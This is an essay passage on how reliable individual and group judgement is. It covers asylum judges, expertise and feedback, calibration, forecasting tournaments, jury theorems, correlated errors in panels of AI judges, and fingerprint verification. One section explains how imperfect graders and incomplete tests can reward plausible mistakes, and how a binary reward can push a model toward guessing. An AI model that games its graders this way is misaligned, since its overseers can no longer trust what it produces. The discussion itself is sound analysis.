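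Another difficulty is that TRAC's figures cover six years, and judges who sat in different years worked under different policies. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that the national grant rate fell from over 50% earlier in President Biden's term to 5.5% in June 2026. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the beginning, by 33 percentage points on average. A difference in denial rates between a judge who left in 2022 and one who arrived in 2025 may therefore be due mostly to when they served.

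Luck alone would produce a much smaller gap between judges than the one in Miami. If 22 judges all applied the same standard and granted 30% of claims in the long run, the highest grant rate over 50 cases each would typically exceed the lowest by about 25 points. The actual gap in Miami was more than three times as large. Later samples are often bigger. TRAC lists a San Francisco judge who refused 2.0% of 1,187 claims between 2021 and mid-2026, and another in the same court who refused 77.9% of 136 claims. Chance would rarely move the second figure by more than about seven points either way.

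The assumption that each case has one right answer is harder to defend. "Well-founded" has no numerical threshold, and two careful judges may disagree about how much danger is enough, or about whether to believe a witness. If the law would accept either answer in some share of cases, judges can differ on those cases without error, so we must also subtract that share from the gap. If the law left half of the Colombian cases open, the two Miami judges would still have been wrong in at least 16.5% of all their cases on average. The law would have to leave 83% of the cases open before it was possible that neither judge had made an error. Even then, the outcome for most applicants would have depended on which judge they got.

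Whether a decision is correct also depends on whether we compare it with the file or with the facts. Applicants with legal representation won 45.6% of the time and those without it 16.3%. Lawyers may pick the stronger claims, but they also find documents and expert witnesses. A judge who refuses a genuine refugee because the file contains no evidence may have applied the law correctly and still have sent someone back to danger. The bound holds under either standard, as long as both judges receive the same mix of cases, but a judge could do well by one and badly by the other.

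Criminal sentencing leaves judges more room. If a statute allows two to ten years, and two judges who see the same kinds of offender impose averages of three and eight years, both have stayed within the law. Their difference shows error only if each offender has one right sentence, in which case the judges' average distances from it must add up to at least five years. The United States adopted sentencing guidelines in the hope that punishment would depend on the offence and the offender's record instead of on the judge. A reviewer can compare a sentence with the guidelines, but judges who follow a bad guideline will be consistently wrong.

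Asylum judges get little information that could help them correct their own mistakes. A judge who refuses a claim seldom hears what happens to the applicant afterwards. If the case is appealed, she can learn what someone else thinks of her decision. According to TRAC, judges have been able to compare their own refusal rates with their colleagues' since 2006. A campaign by the immigration courts to reduce disparities also seems to have worked while it lasted. But comparing refusal rates shows a judge only that she is unusual. If her colleagues refuse too many claims, she will make more mistakes by moving towards their average.

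### Where experts can learn from experience

Some professionals learn to judge well alone. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure. They spent several years trying to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the expert is trying to judge. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

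They treat intuition as recognition, an idea from Herbert Simon. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill has seen many sick babies, and something about this one matches them, even if she can't say what. Chess masters also rely on recognition. Larrick and Feiler (2015) recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* that masters who glance at a position from a real game remember it far better than novices do, but that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

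People can't learn from practice without valid cues. If public information could predict next month's price of a share, traders would already have bought or sold on it and the price would have moved. Financial analysts can therefore become good at estimating what a company is worth but still be unable to predict whether its shares will rise. Valid cues needn't make every outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her decisions improve with experience because the odds stay the same.

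James Shanteau compared whole professions in 1992. He found expertise in many of them, including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, admissions officers, intelligence analysts and court judges performed poorly. The fields where experts did well tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback. Physicians, nurses and auditors fell into both groups because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud.

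This contrast is only suggestive, because professions differ in many ways besides feedback and researchers hold them to different standards. Kahneman and Klein point out that researchers in Klein's tradition compare professionals with their best colleagues, while those in Kahneman's often compare them with a statistical formula that makes the best use of the same information. A psychologist could easily do better than a novice but worse than the formula. A fire captain whom colleagues admire might also do worse than a formula if one existed for that work.

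In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better than professionals in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and professionals did better in 8. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer for the same information. The formulas were also often wrong, but less often than the professionals. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people do worse than formulas where cues are weak, but they deny that the results show general incompetence. Where simple, valid cues exist, people usually find them if they have enough experience and prompt feedback.

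Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician became known for predicting which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches and didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting people, and each success gave him another reason to trust his method.

A more ordinary problem is that decisions often determine which results people see. A manager learns how the people she hired turn out but hears nothing about the ones she rejected. If she hires only graduates of famous universities and 80% of them do well, she may conclude that a famous university is a good sign, even though 80% of the others might have done well too. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar bias in shopkeepers who estimate demand from past sales. Unsold stock shows them exactly how far they overestimated, but when they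 sell out they can't tell how many more customers would have bought. Over time they come to underestimate demand, even with training and a reward for accuracy.

### Confidence and calibration

Experts with good feedback and experts with bad feedback can feel equally sure. Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. People tend to be more confident when their information is consistent, so several weak reports that repeat one another can make someone very sure of something false. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5, and a single addition would expose the mistake, but about half the students at the most selective American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at some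 less selective ones.

When people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Larrick and Feiler contrast this with a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, in which it rained 90% of the time when meteorologists had given a 90% chance of rain. Weather forecasters make a prediction every day and learn within a day whether it was right. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses also learn results quickly, and they were nearly as well calibrated.

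In 2013, Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale. These ratings aren't probabilities, so they don't measure exactly how overconfident the physicians were. Still, a physician relying on her own sense of certainty would have had little reason to seek help with the harder cases.

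Gaps in feedback may be part of the explanation. Larrick and Feiler note that an emergency physician sees how a patient responds in the first few hours, but often not what happens over the following months. Later treatment can hide an early mistake, and the patients who come back are not typical of those who were treated. But written cases also remove the patient, which can matter a great deal. In an experiment on diagnosing skin diseases, experienced doctors were less accurate when they worked from a list of symptoms than when they examined a photograph in their usual way. Trainees were more accurate when they read the list before looking at the photograph.

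### Forecasting tournaments

Political forecasters lack the daily results and stable cues that weather forecasters have. Philip Tetlock followed political and economic experts for many years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this mainly to the task itself. Too much depends on accidents for anyone to foresee events far ahead, so no amount of feedback would have helped.

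Over shorter periods, an organiser can create the missing feedback. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the competing groups, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability that clearly defined events would happen by a stated date. The organisers graded them with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

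Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report what they really think. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she expects 0.30, and if she says 50% to be safe, she gets 0.25. A pundit on television has no such incentive, because vague predictions are hard to mark wrong.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so its results are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of professions. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%. By Tetlock's account, people in teams were 23% more accurate in the first year than people working alone. The organisers also put the best forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, together in teams. Their accuracy improved further, although changes in luck would ordinarily have moved it back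 towards the average. Since everyone in the tournament received scores, the comparisons can't show how much the scores themselves contributed.

A trained forecaster applies what she has learned to the next question, but a teammate who points out an overlooked news report may improve only that day's answer.

Such contests can include language models too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that includes questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers during training. In October 2025, the best models forecast better than the general public but still worse than superforecasters. The institute's trend line projected that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

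### Graded answers and AI models

Larrick and Feiler compare the best conditions for learning to a video game, where the rules stay fixed, results come at once, and a player who fails can try again right away. Developers can create these conditions for a language model in mathematics and programming. In one common method, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer against the known one, scoring it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of eight solutions match. The average score is 0.25, so those two score 0.75 above average and the other six score 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make solutions like the two that matched more likely and solutions like the other six less likely.

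After training the model on many problems, the developers fix its weights. It can then solve new problems without the answer key or the grading program. DeepSeek's model, which learned from this kind of reward, can re-evaluate its first approach when nobody is checking, much as the retired examiner can mark alone. But a working weather forecaster keeps receiving results, while a model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from its later mistakes unless its developers collect them and train it again.

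The grading scheme also affects what the model learns about its own uncertainty. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3, while "I don't know" scores 0, so training favours guessing. A Brier score on the model's stated confidence would remove this incentive, because a wrong answer given with high confidence would score worse than one given with low confidence.

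No program can check the answers to many of the questions people ask, such as whether an asylum claim is well founded or whether a business plan will succeed in ten years. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such answers, but training then rewards whatever the graders approve of. If the graders can't tell a plausible mistake from a right answer, both earn the same grade, and training does nothing to discourage the mistake. Incomplete software tests cause the same problem because a faulty program that passes them earns full marks. The model's success rate may rise throughout training, much as the typhoid physician's did.

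### Skills that others helped to form

All this is good evidence for causal dependence, the claim that other people help to form a person's or a model's skill. They do much more than mark answers. Medical students begin with the results of thousands of earlier studies and only then learn from their own patients. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. One of their examples is that people can avoid poisonous mushrooms because an earlier generation ate them. A community can also pass on its errors, even to careful students, as when doctors taught one another for centuries to bleed their patients.

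These cases give less support to constitutive dependence, the claim that other people are part of the process that produces the answer. A forecaster who has had an hour of training, or a model with fixed weights, can answer the next question without help from whoever did the training. The weather forecaster is a mixed case. Her calibration may come from years of daily results, but each forecast also uses measurements from weather stations and computer models that other people built. If the stations and models stopped working, her forecasts would get worse at once, even though she would still know everything she had learned.

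The asylum courts illustrate evidential dependence, the need for an outside standard to show who is reliable. If cases were assigned almost at random and the law settled the outcome in enough of them, the gap between the two Miami judges proves that at least one was often wrong. Either judge may have been right in almost every case. More decisions of the same kind would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which judge was right.

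## How a group's reliability departs from that of its members

A court that can't tell which of its judges is right could have several of them decide each case and follow the majority. If most of the judges get a case right, they outvote those who get it wrong, and nobody has to find anyone else's mistake. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable a group can become in this way.

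### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that n judges choose between two answers, and that n is odd so that they can't tie. Each is right with probability p. They also err independently, so learning that one judge got a case wrong tells us nothing about whether another did. The probability that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Suppose nine judges decide by majority vote, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 17%, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five judges from nine. The chances for six, seven, eight and nine are about 27%, 27%, 16% and 4%. The group is therefore right about 90% of the time, which makes it far more reliable than any of its members.

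By Condorcet's theorem, if each member of a group is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of twenty-five. If each member is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. With nine judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

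### Correlated errors

Real judges rarely err independently. Two radiologists who trained at the same hospital may both miss a kind of tumour that their teachers never showed them. Their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur in the same cases.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 cases out of 100. If they err independently, they should both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on 18, the correlation between their errors is (0.18 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43. If they are wrong on exactly the same 30 cases, the correlation is 1.

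The survey statistician Leslie Kish dealt with a similar problem. A pollster who interviews five members of one household learns less than she would from five strangers. For independent judges, the variance of the panel's average error is v/n, where v is the variance for a single judge. If the average correlation between pairs of judges is ρ, the variance rises to v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. To find how many independent judges would give the same variance, we set this equal to v/m and solve for m, the effective number of votes:

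m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, the panel's effective number of votes equals its actual number, and when ρ = 1 it is one. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 have 9/4.52, or about two, effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 here.

### Nine AI judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some use a panel of several, hoping that they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the newest models.

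Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Earlier researchers had asked 100 people about each pair, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. The main test used 1,000 pairs, split equally among those where people mostly agreed, those where they disagreed somewhat and those where they disagreed a lot.

Kohli then coded each model's 1,000 results as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and calculated the correlation for each of the 36 pairs of models. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. By Kish's formula, the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Panels of five of these models would have averaged 1.96. A second method, which doesn't assume that all pairs are about equally correlated, gave 2.16 for the full panel.

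All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli puts the figure for independent judges at about 0.02%.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the items. The models averaged 67.5% individually, so voting helped, but the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, nearly matched the majority at 71.8%. On two further sets of language questions, the best model beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. But nobody can identify the best model without an answer key, so someone without one may still do well to use the majority vote.

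To measure how much the correlations reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose members made the same kinds of error as the real models, but independently. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. More sophisticated statistical methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap on any dataset, excluding one method with unstable results.

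Some questions are hard for everyone, so judges' errors are correlated even if they share no blind spots. Kohli allowed for this by giving each model separate error rates for items with low, moderate and high human disagreement, and found that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty. These figures may well be too low, since a question can be hard for language models without being hard for people. But anyone who relies on the vote gets the same wrong answers whether the models share a blind spot or the question is hard.

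The answer key is also debatable on items where people disagreed a lot. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, better but still far from nine. Kohli also tried RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is less a matter of opinion. There the average correlation was 0.44, and the nine models had 1.99 effective votes.

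Rewording the instructions made little difference, and having the models reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. Choosing models from different companies also helped little. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs across companies, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. When Kohli drew ten human answers per item from the original 100, they amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison is probably biased in people's favor, because a mistake shared by most of the 100 would count as the right answer.

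Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are at least as correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench items, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three had only 1.4 effective votes. A panel of ten judges, made from five small, less accurate models with two sets of instructions each, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and between three and four effective votes.

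### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of votes doesn't measure how often a panel is right. On those 400 items, the majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, with 1.4 effective votes. The majority vote of the ten weak judges was right 60.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong, with 3.75 effective votes. A mixed panel of six strong and five weak models had 3.83 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models.

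Panels with equally accurate members and the same effective number of votes can perform very differently. Take nine judges who are each right 70% of the time. In one panel, all nine repeat a single judge's opinion on 43% of the cases and decide independently on the rest. In another, all nine get the easy half of the cases right, and on the hard half each judge is independently right 40% of the time. In both panels, the correlation between judges' errors is 0.43, which gives two effective votes. But the majority is right 81% of the time in the first panel and only 63% in the second, which is worse than any of its members alone. Each judge in the second panel is wrong more often than right on the hard cases, so majority voting makes errors on those cases more frequent.

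Something like this may have happened when Hossain and colleagues gave their judges 300 comparisons from a dataset about the safety of AI responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority verdict was right only 68% of the time.

Correlated votes can also mislead people who compare two AI systems. Ten judges who vote on 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes. For one type of question, a statistical test that treated each vote as a separate piece of evidence found a significant difference in 79% of samples. A test that counted each pair of responses only once found a significant difference in 52%.

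### Independence and criticism

People often give more weight to agreement among experts who reached their views independently. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that they are right. He argued that, other things being equal, a hypothesis is more likely to be true if more independent experts agree on it. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, replies that independence alone can't establish this.

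Suppose two groups of experts consider the same 100 hypotheses, half of which are true. The more independent group unanimously accepts 30 true hypotheses and 5 false ones, so 86% of those it agrees on are true. The members of the other group influence one another, so they agree more often and unanimously accept 45. Their share of true hypotheses is 67% if the ten extra ones are all false and 89% if they are all true. Dellsén assumed that both groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis, so any extra agreement had to be on false ones. He would have got the opposite result if he had assumed that both are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis.

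Wright thinks independence is valuable because it broadens the range of criticism. Suppose Iris accepts a hypothesis only because her colleague Jill does. Iris may know of an objection that has never occurred to Jill, and now nobody will raise it. A group that examines a hypothesis from more directions is less likely to accept it by mistake. Wright calls this critical triangulation and credits Mill and Longino with partly inspiring the idea.

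So experts should have different backgrounds as well as make up their own minds. Three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve will probably raise similar objections to a claim about unemployment, even if they think independently. If an experimental economist and a sociologist replace two of them, the group will probably raise a wider range of objections.

Experts can also talk to one another without losing this benefit. If Jill gives Iris an argument and Iris checks it against her own knowledge, their verdicts will become more correlated, but both may become more reliable. A low correlation is therefore not always a good sign.

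Wright concedes that critical triangulation is a claim about how groups actually reason and that other mechanisms may work against it. The claim also covers only the false hypotheses that a group accepts. A group with more critics may also reject more true hypotheses, much as a stricter check may catch more errors but spoil more right answers.

### The erratic juror

Wright's experts are all competent, but a group can sometimes gain from a member who is usually wrong. In *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability*, Daoust (2022) imagines jurors who vote "guilty" or "not guilty" without discussing the case. In his main example, 65% of cases are ordinary and 35% are what he calls specialty problems. Regular jurors are right on 99% of ordinary cases and 50% of specialty ones. Erratic jurors, who reason in unorthodox ways, are right on 10% of ordinary cases and 90% of specialty ones.

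| | Ordinary cases | Specialty cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regular juror | 99% | 50% | 81.9% |
| One erratic juror | 10% | 90% | 38% |
| Majority of five regular jurors | over 99.9% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Majority of three regular and two erratic jurors | 97.6% | 80% | 91.4% |

Five regular jurors are hardly more accurate than one, because a single regular juror almost never errs on ordinary cases, and on specialty cases regular jurors guess at random, so a majority vote of five is no more accurate than one juror's guess.

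Two erratic jurors do little harm on ordinary cases, because the three regular jurors are all right 97% of the time and can outvote them. On specialty cases the regular jurors usually split, so the erratic jurors can decide the verdict. Both erratic jurors are right in 81% of these cases, and the jury then needs only one of the three regular jurors to be right, which happens 87.5% of the time. Counting the cases in which one or neither of the erratic jurors is right, the jury reaches the right verdict on 80% of specialty cases.

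The same calculation gives a reliability of 87.7% for a jury with one erratic juror and 91.4% with two. With three, it falls to 49%, because three erratic jurors can outvote the regular jurors on ordinary cases. In another of Daoust's examples, with fifteen weaker jurors, replacing one regular juror with an erratic one raises the jury's reliability only from 80.3% to 80.7%, and replacing a second lowers it to 79.7%.

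Daoust assumes that jurors vote independently within each type of case. But across all cases the regular jurors' errors are correlated, because they all do badly on specialty problems. With his numbers the correlation is about 0.37, so five regular jurors are equivalent to only about two independent ones. The correlation between a regular juror's errors and an erratic juror's is about −0.48, because each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

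The example also depends on nobody being able to tell the two types of case apart. If the court could, it would let the three regular jurors decide the ordinary cases and one erratic juror decide the specialty ones, and it would be right about 96% of the time. An erratic juror who could tell the difference might use regular methods on ordinary cases and her own on the rest, which would make both her and the jury more reliable. If she can't, adopting the regular jurors' methods throughout would raise her own reliability from 38% to about 82% but lower the jury's from 91.4% to 87.7%.

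This is a problem for Goldman's 2014 principle that, other things being equal, a group's belief is better justified if more of its members are justified in holding it. Daoust suggests that the principle may hold if we apply it to one type of problem at a time. But then we have to define the types, which brings back the generality problem.

It is unclear how common erratic jurors are. Someone who is right on only 10% of ordinary cases does far worse than a coin toss, so she must be making the same mistake repeatedly. Daoust's closest real example is the screening of grant proposals, where reviewers often vote without meeting. Some reject good proposals that are slightly confusing, and others support proposals that could never work. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied such reviewers and reported that people thought some of them were unreliable, but she did not show that any were wrong more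 than half the time.

### The Independence Thesis

Daoust's jurors never learn from one another, whereas scientists usually do. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks ask whether the methods that work for a lone scientist also work for a community. The thesis is that good individual methods may produce a bad group, and that a group may be good even if its members use methods that would be bad for someone working alone.

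In the medical version of their model, each doctor treats one patient per round, chooses among several treatments and sees how well the chosen one works. She also sees the results of her neighbours in a fixed network of doctors. Each treatment has a constant average benefit, but its effect varies between patients, so no finite number of results can prove which treatment is best. A method succeeds if the probability that the doctor chooses a best treatment approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

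A doctor who always chooses the treatment with the best record so far may never retry the best treatment if it does badly on its first patient. She can avoid this by picking a treatment at random with probability 1/n in round n and otherwise using the one with the best record. Her random trials become rarer but never stop, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. She can expect about five in the first hundred rounds, and eventually enough to make up for any unlucky start.

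Now suppose she experiments less when she can see other people's results. In a group of three doctors who share their results, each lowers her probability of a random trial to 1/n³. But 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to only about 1.2, so each doctor can expect little more than one random trial however long she works. If the best treatment has looked poor by then, the group may never return to it, even though the same method succeeds for a doctor who works alone. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues call this failure groupthink.

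Their example of the opposite kind involves "preferred action" learners, who each have a favourite treatment. In round n, such a doctor uses her favourite with probability 1/n and otherwise uses the treatment with the best record so far. If she works alone and her favourite does well on the first patient, she may never try another treatment, even a much better one.

But if the group has at least one such doctor for every treatment, and the network connects them all, the whole group will learn to use a best treatment, even though none of these doctors could rely on her method if she worked alone. One of them favours a best treatment and keeps returning to it, however badly it did at first. Over time her results show how good it is. Her neighbours see those results and switch, then their neighbours do the same, until everyone uses a best treatment.

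Mayo-Wilson and colleagues think cognitive psychology works somewhat like this. Researchers have favourite theories of human concepts and mostly test those, but strong evidence can persuade them to work on another.

The two halves of the thesis hold if we judge methods by how well they work for someone alone. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which a method must succeed in every network, however badly the other people in it choose. For example, a doctor might choose each treatment with a probability proportional to the total benefit she has seen from it. This works if she is alone, but stubborn neighbours who keep using a poor treatment can keep adding to its total, which makes her more likely to choose it.

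If every member of a group uses a method that succeeds in every network, the group always succeeds, because each member succeeds whoever the others are. The converse is false, since a suitable group of doctors with favourite treatments succeeds in any larger network it belongs to, although none of their methods succeeds in every network.

The theorem gives the individualist some support, since sufficiently robust individuals can't form a failing group. But an individual can meet the stricter standard by ignoring everyone else. A doctor who experiments with probability 1/n and considers only her own patients will succeed in any network, because her neighbours don't affect her choices. A profession of such doctors would eventually find the best treatment, but each doctor would have to find it separately, and many more patients would get the wrong one in the meantime.

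None of these theorems gives the share of right answers after any finite number of rounds. Two methods may both succeed in the long run even if one needs a hundred patients and the other a hundred million.

### Do mistaken members often make a group succeed?

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that both halves of the thesis are possible, but they doubt that real groups often succeed because their members are irrational. They argue that researchers who look closely at seemingly irrational behaviour often find a sense in which it is reasonable. They also think it would be a strange coincidence if people's errors regularly helped the group. They see no such puzzle when rational people produce a bad result together, because nothing makes individual choices add up to what is best for everyone.

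Their main example is the information cascade, in which people act in turn, seeing earlier people's choices but not their evidence. In a laboratory version, two-thirds of the balls in one urn are white and two-thirds in the other are black. The experimenter picks an urn at random. Participants take turns privately seeing one ball drawn from it and then publicly guessing which urn it is. Each ball is returned before the next draw.

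Suppose the first two participants see white balls and guess the mostly white urn. If the third sees a black ball, the evidence is still two to one for white, so she should guess white too. Everyone after her should do the same, whatever colour they see. The whole group then relies on the first two balls, and if those were misleading, everyone guesses wrong.

Many participants don't follow the crowd in this way. In Anderson and Holt's original experiment, when the ball a participant had seen conflicted with the evidence as a whole, 26% of guesses followed the ball. In a later study, when participants could have started a cascade, professional traders followed their own ball 51% of the time and students 39%. The traders earned about as much as the students and avoided more of the wrong cascades.

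On the standard account, people who stick to their own ball are irrational, and their mistake helps the group by revealing new evidence. Rich and Liu simulated ten players to see how much it helps. The third player is right 74% of the time if she goes by all the evidence and 67% if she follows her own ball. When she follows her own ball, each player from the fifth to the tenth is right two or three percentage points more often, but the average for all ten rises only from 75.2% to 75.9%.

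Rich and Liu compare the third player's choice to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays. If the same people play many rounds and change places, someone who gives up seven points as the third player can gain when others do the same for her. Rich and Liu put the benefit to a later player at three points, which in a group of ten gives everyone an average gain of about 1.6 points in the rounds where they occupy one of the places that matter. If the benefit is instead about 2.3 points, the average in the simulation, the gain is about one point.

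Cooperation of this kind could make it rational for people to follow their own ball, at least if they expect others to reciprocate. Rich and Liu offer this as one hypothesis among several and haven't shown that it explains what the participants did.

Their doubts are about irrationality, but a rational choice can still make someone less reliable. Even if the third player has excellent reasons to follow her own ball, doing so makes her right 67% of the time instead of 74%, and it makes later players right more often. Similarly, a doctor may reasonably keep returning to her favourite treatment if she knows that colleagues are testing the others. If those colleagues left, the same method could keep her from ever finding the best treatment.

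## Second readers, self-checking and appeals

A majority vote settles a case without anyone examining why the judges disagree. A second judge can be more useful if her disagreement makes someone look at the case again. Fingerprint laboratories, breast-screening programmes and courts all rely on second judges in this way, but they differ in which cases a second judge sees and how much she knows about the first verdict.

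### Fingerprints examined twice

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, an often smudged mark left at a crime scene, with a clearer print from a known person. She can decide that both came from the same finger (an identification) or from different fingers (an exclusion), or she can call the comparison inconclusive. An FBI committee called for better evidence about these decisions after a misidentified print misled investigators of the 2004 Madrid bombing.

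Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers knew which pairs matched, and they chose hard ones, including lookalikes from a database of more than 58 million people. The examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, or about 0.1%, and false exclusions in 7.5% of comparisons of matching pairs. 85% of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, though 65% said they did not know of any they had made since their training.

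No two examiners made the same false identification. About 23 people examined each pair, and in five of the six cases a large majority correctly excluded the match. A second examiner who didn't know the first verdict would therefore very likely have disagreed with each false identification. A laboratory has to send her cases with a mixture of verdicts, because if it sends only identifications, she knows what her colleague concluded. Having examiners ask for help when they felt unsure would not have been enough, because they rated only two of their six false identifications as difficult.

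False exclusions overlapped more, because some pairs, often distorted ones, misled several examiners. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly exclude about 0.85% of matching pairs, more than they would if their errors were independent. A blind second examination would still have caught most false exclusions. But the professional guidelines at the time required verification only for identifications, so laboratories concentrated their checking on the verdicts that were least often wrong. They did this because a false identification can help convict an innocent person, and because laboratories make so many exclusions that verifying them all would be expensive.

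A later study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), found much the same with a larger database. Its 156 examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching ones. Again, no examiner repeated another's false identification, while 15% of false exclusions recurred. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the average is a poor guide to any particular examiner's accuracy.

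Examiners can also catch some of their own errors. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 of the original participants 25 of their old pairs about seven months later, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners' original decisions on these pairs included 226 false exclusions. They repeated 68 of them, so they caught 70%. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have caught about 81%.

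Much of that advantage comes from differences in skill between examiners rather than from having a new person look at the evidence. Some examiners made far more false exclusions than others, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be better at the task than they were.

"Caught" also means only that the second verdict was something other than an exclusion. Of the 158 errors that the examiners did not repeat, they changed only 47 to correct identifications. In the other 111 cases, they called the comparison inconclusive or the latent print unusable. The examiners therefore corrected 21% of the original errors on the second look, and their new verdicts gave reason to doubt another 49%.

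### When a check helps

The examiners also made new mistakes on the retest. They wrongly excluded 24 (3%) of 792 randomly chosen matching pairs that they had not wrongly excluded the first time. To judge whether a check is worth having, we need to compare the errors it removes with the errors it adds.

As before, let e be the producer's error rate, d the detection rate and f the share of right answers that the check spoils. The check repairs a share ed of all answers and spoils a share (1 − e)f, so it helps only if

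ed > (1 − e)f

Suppose a producer gets 5% of 1,000 answers wrong, and a check corrects half of the wrong answers (d = 0.5) but spoils 3% of the right ones (f = 0.03). On average, it corrects 25 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils 28.5 of the 950 right ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.35%, even though the check is far more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. The same check would help any producer whose error rate is above f/(d + f), or about 5.7%. The simplest way to make it help the producer with the 5% error rate would be to bring f below 2.6%.

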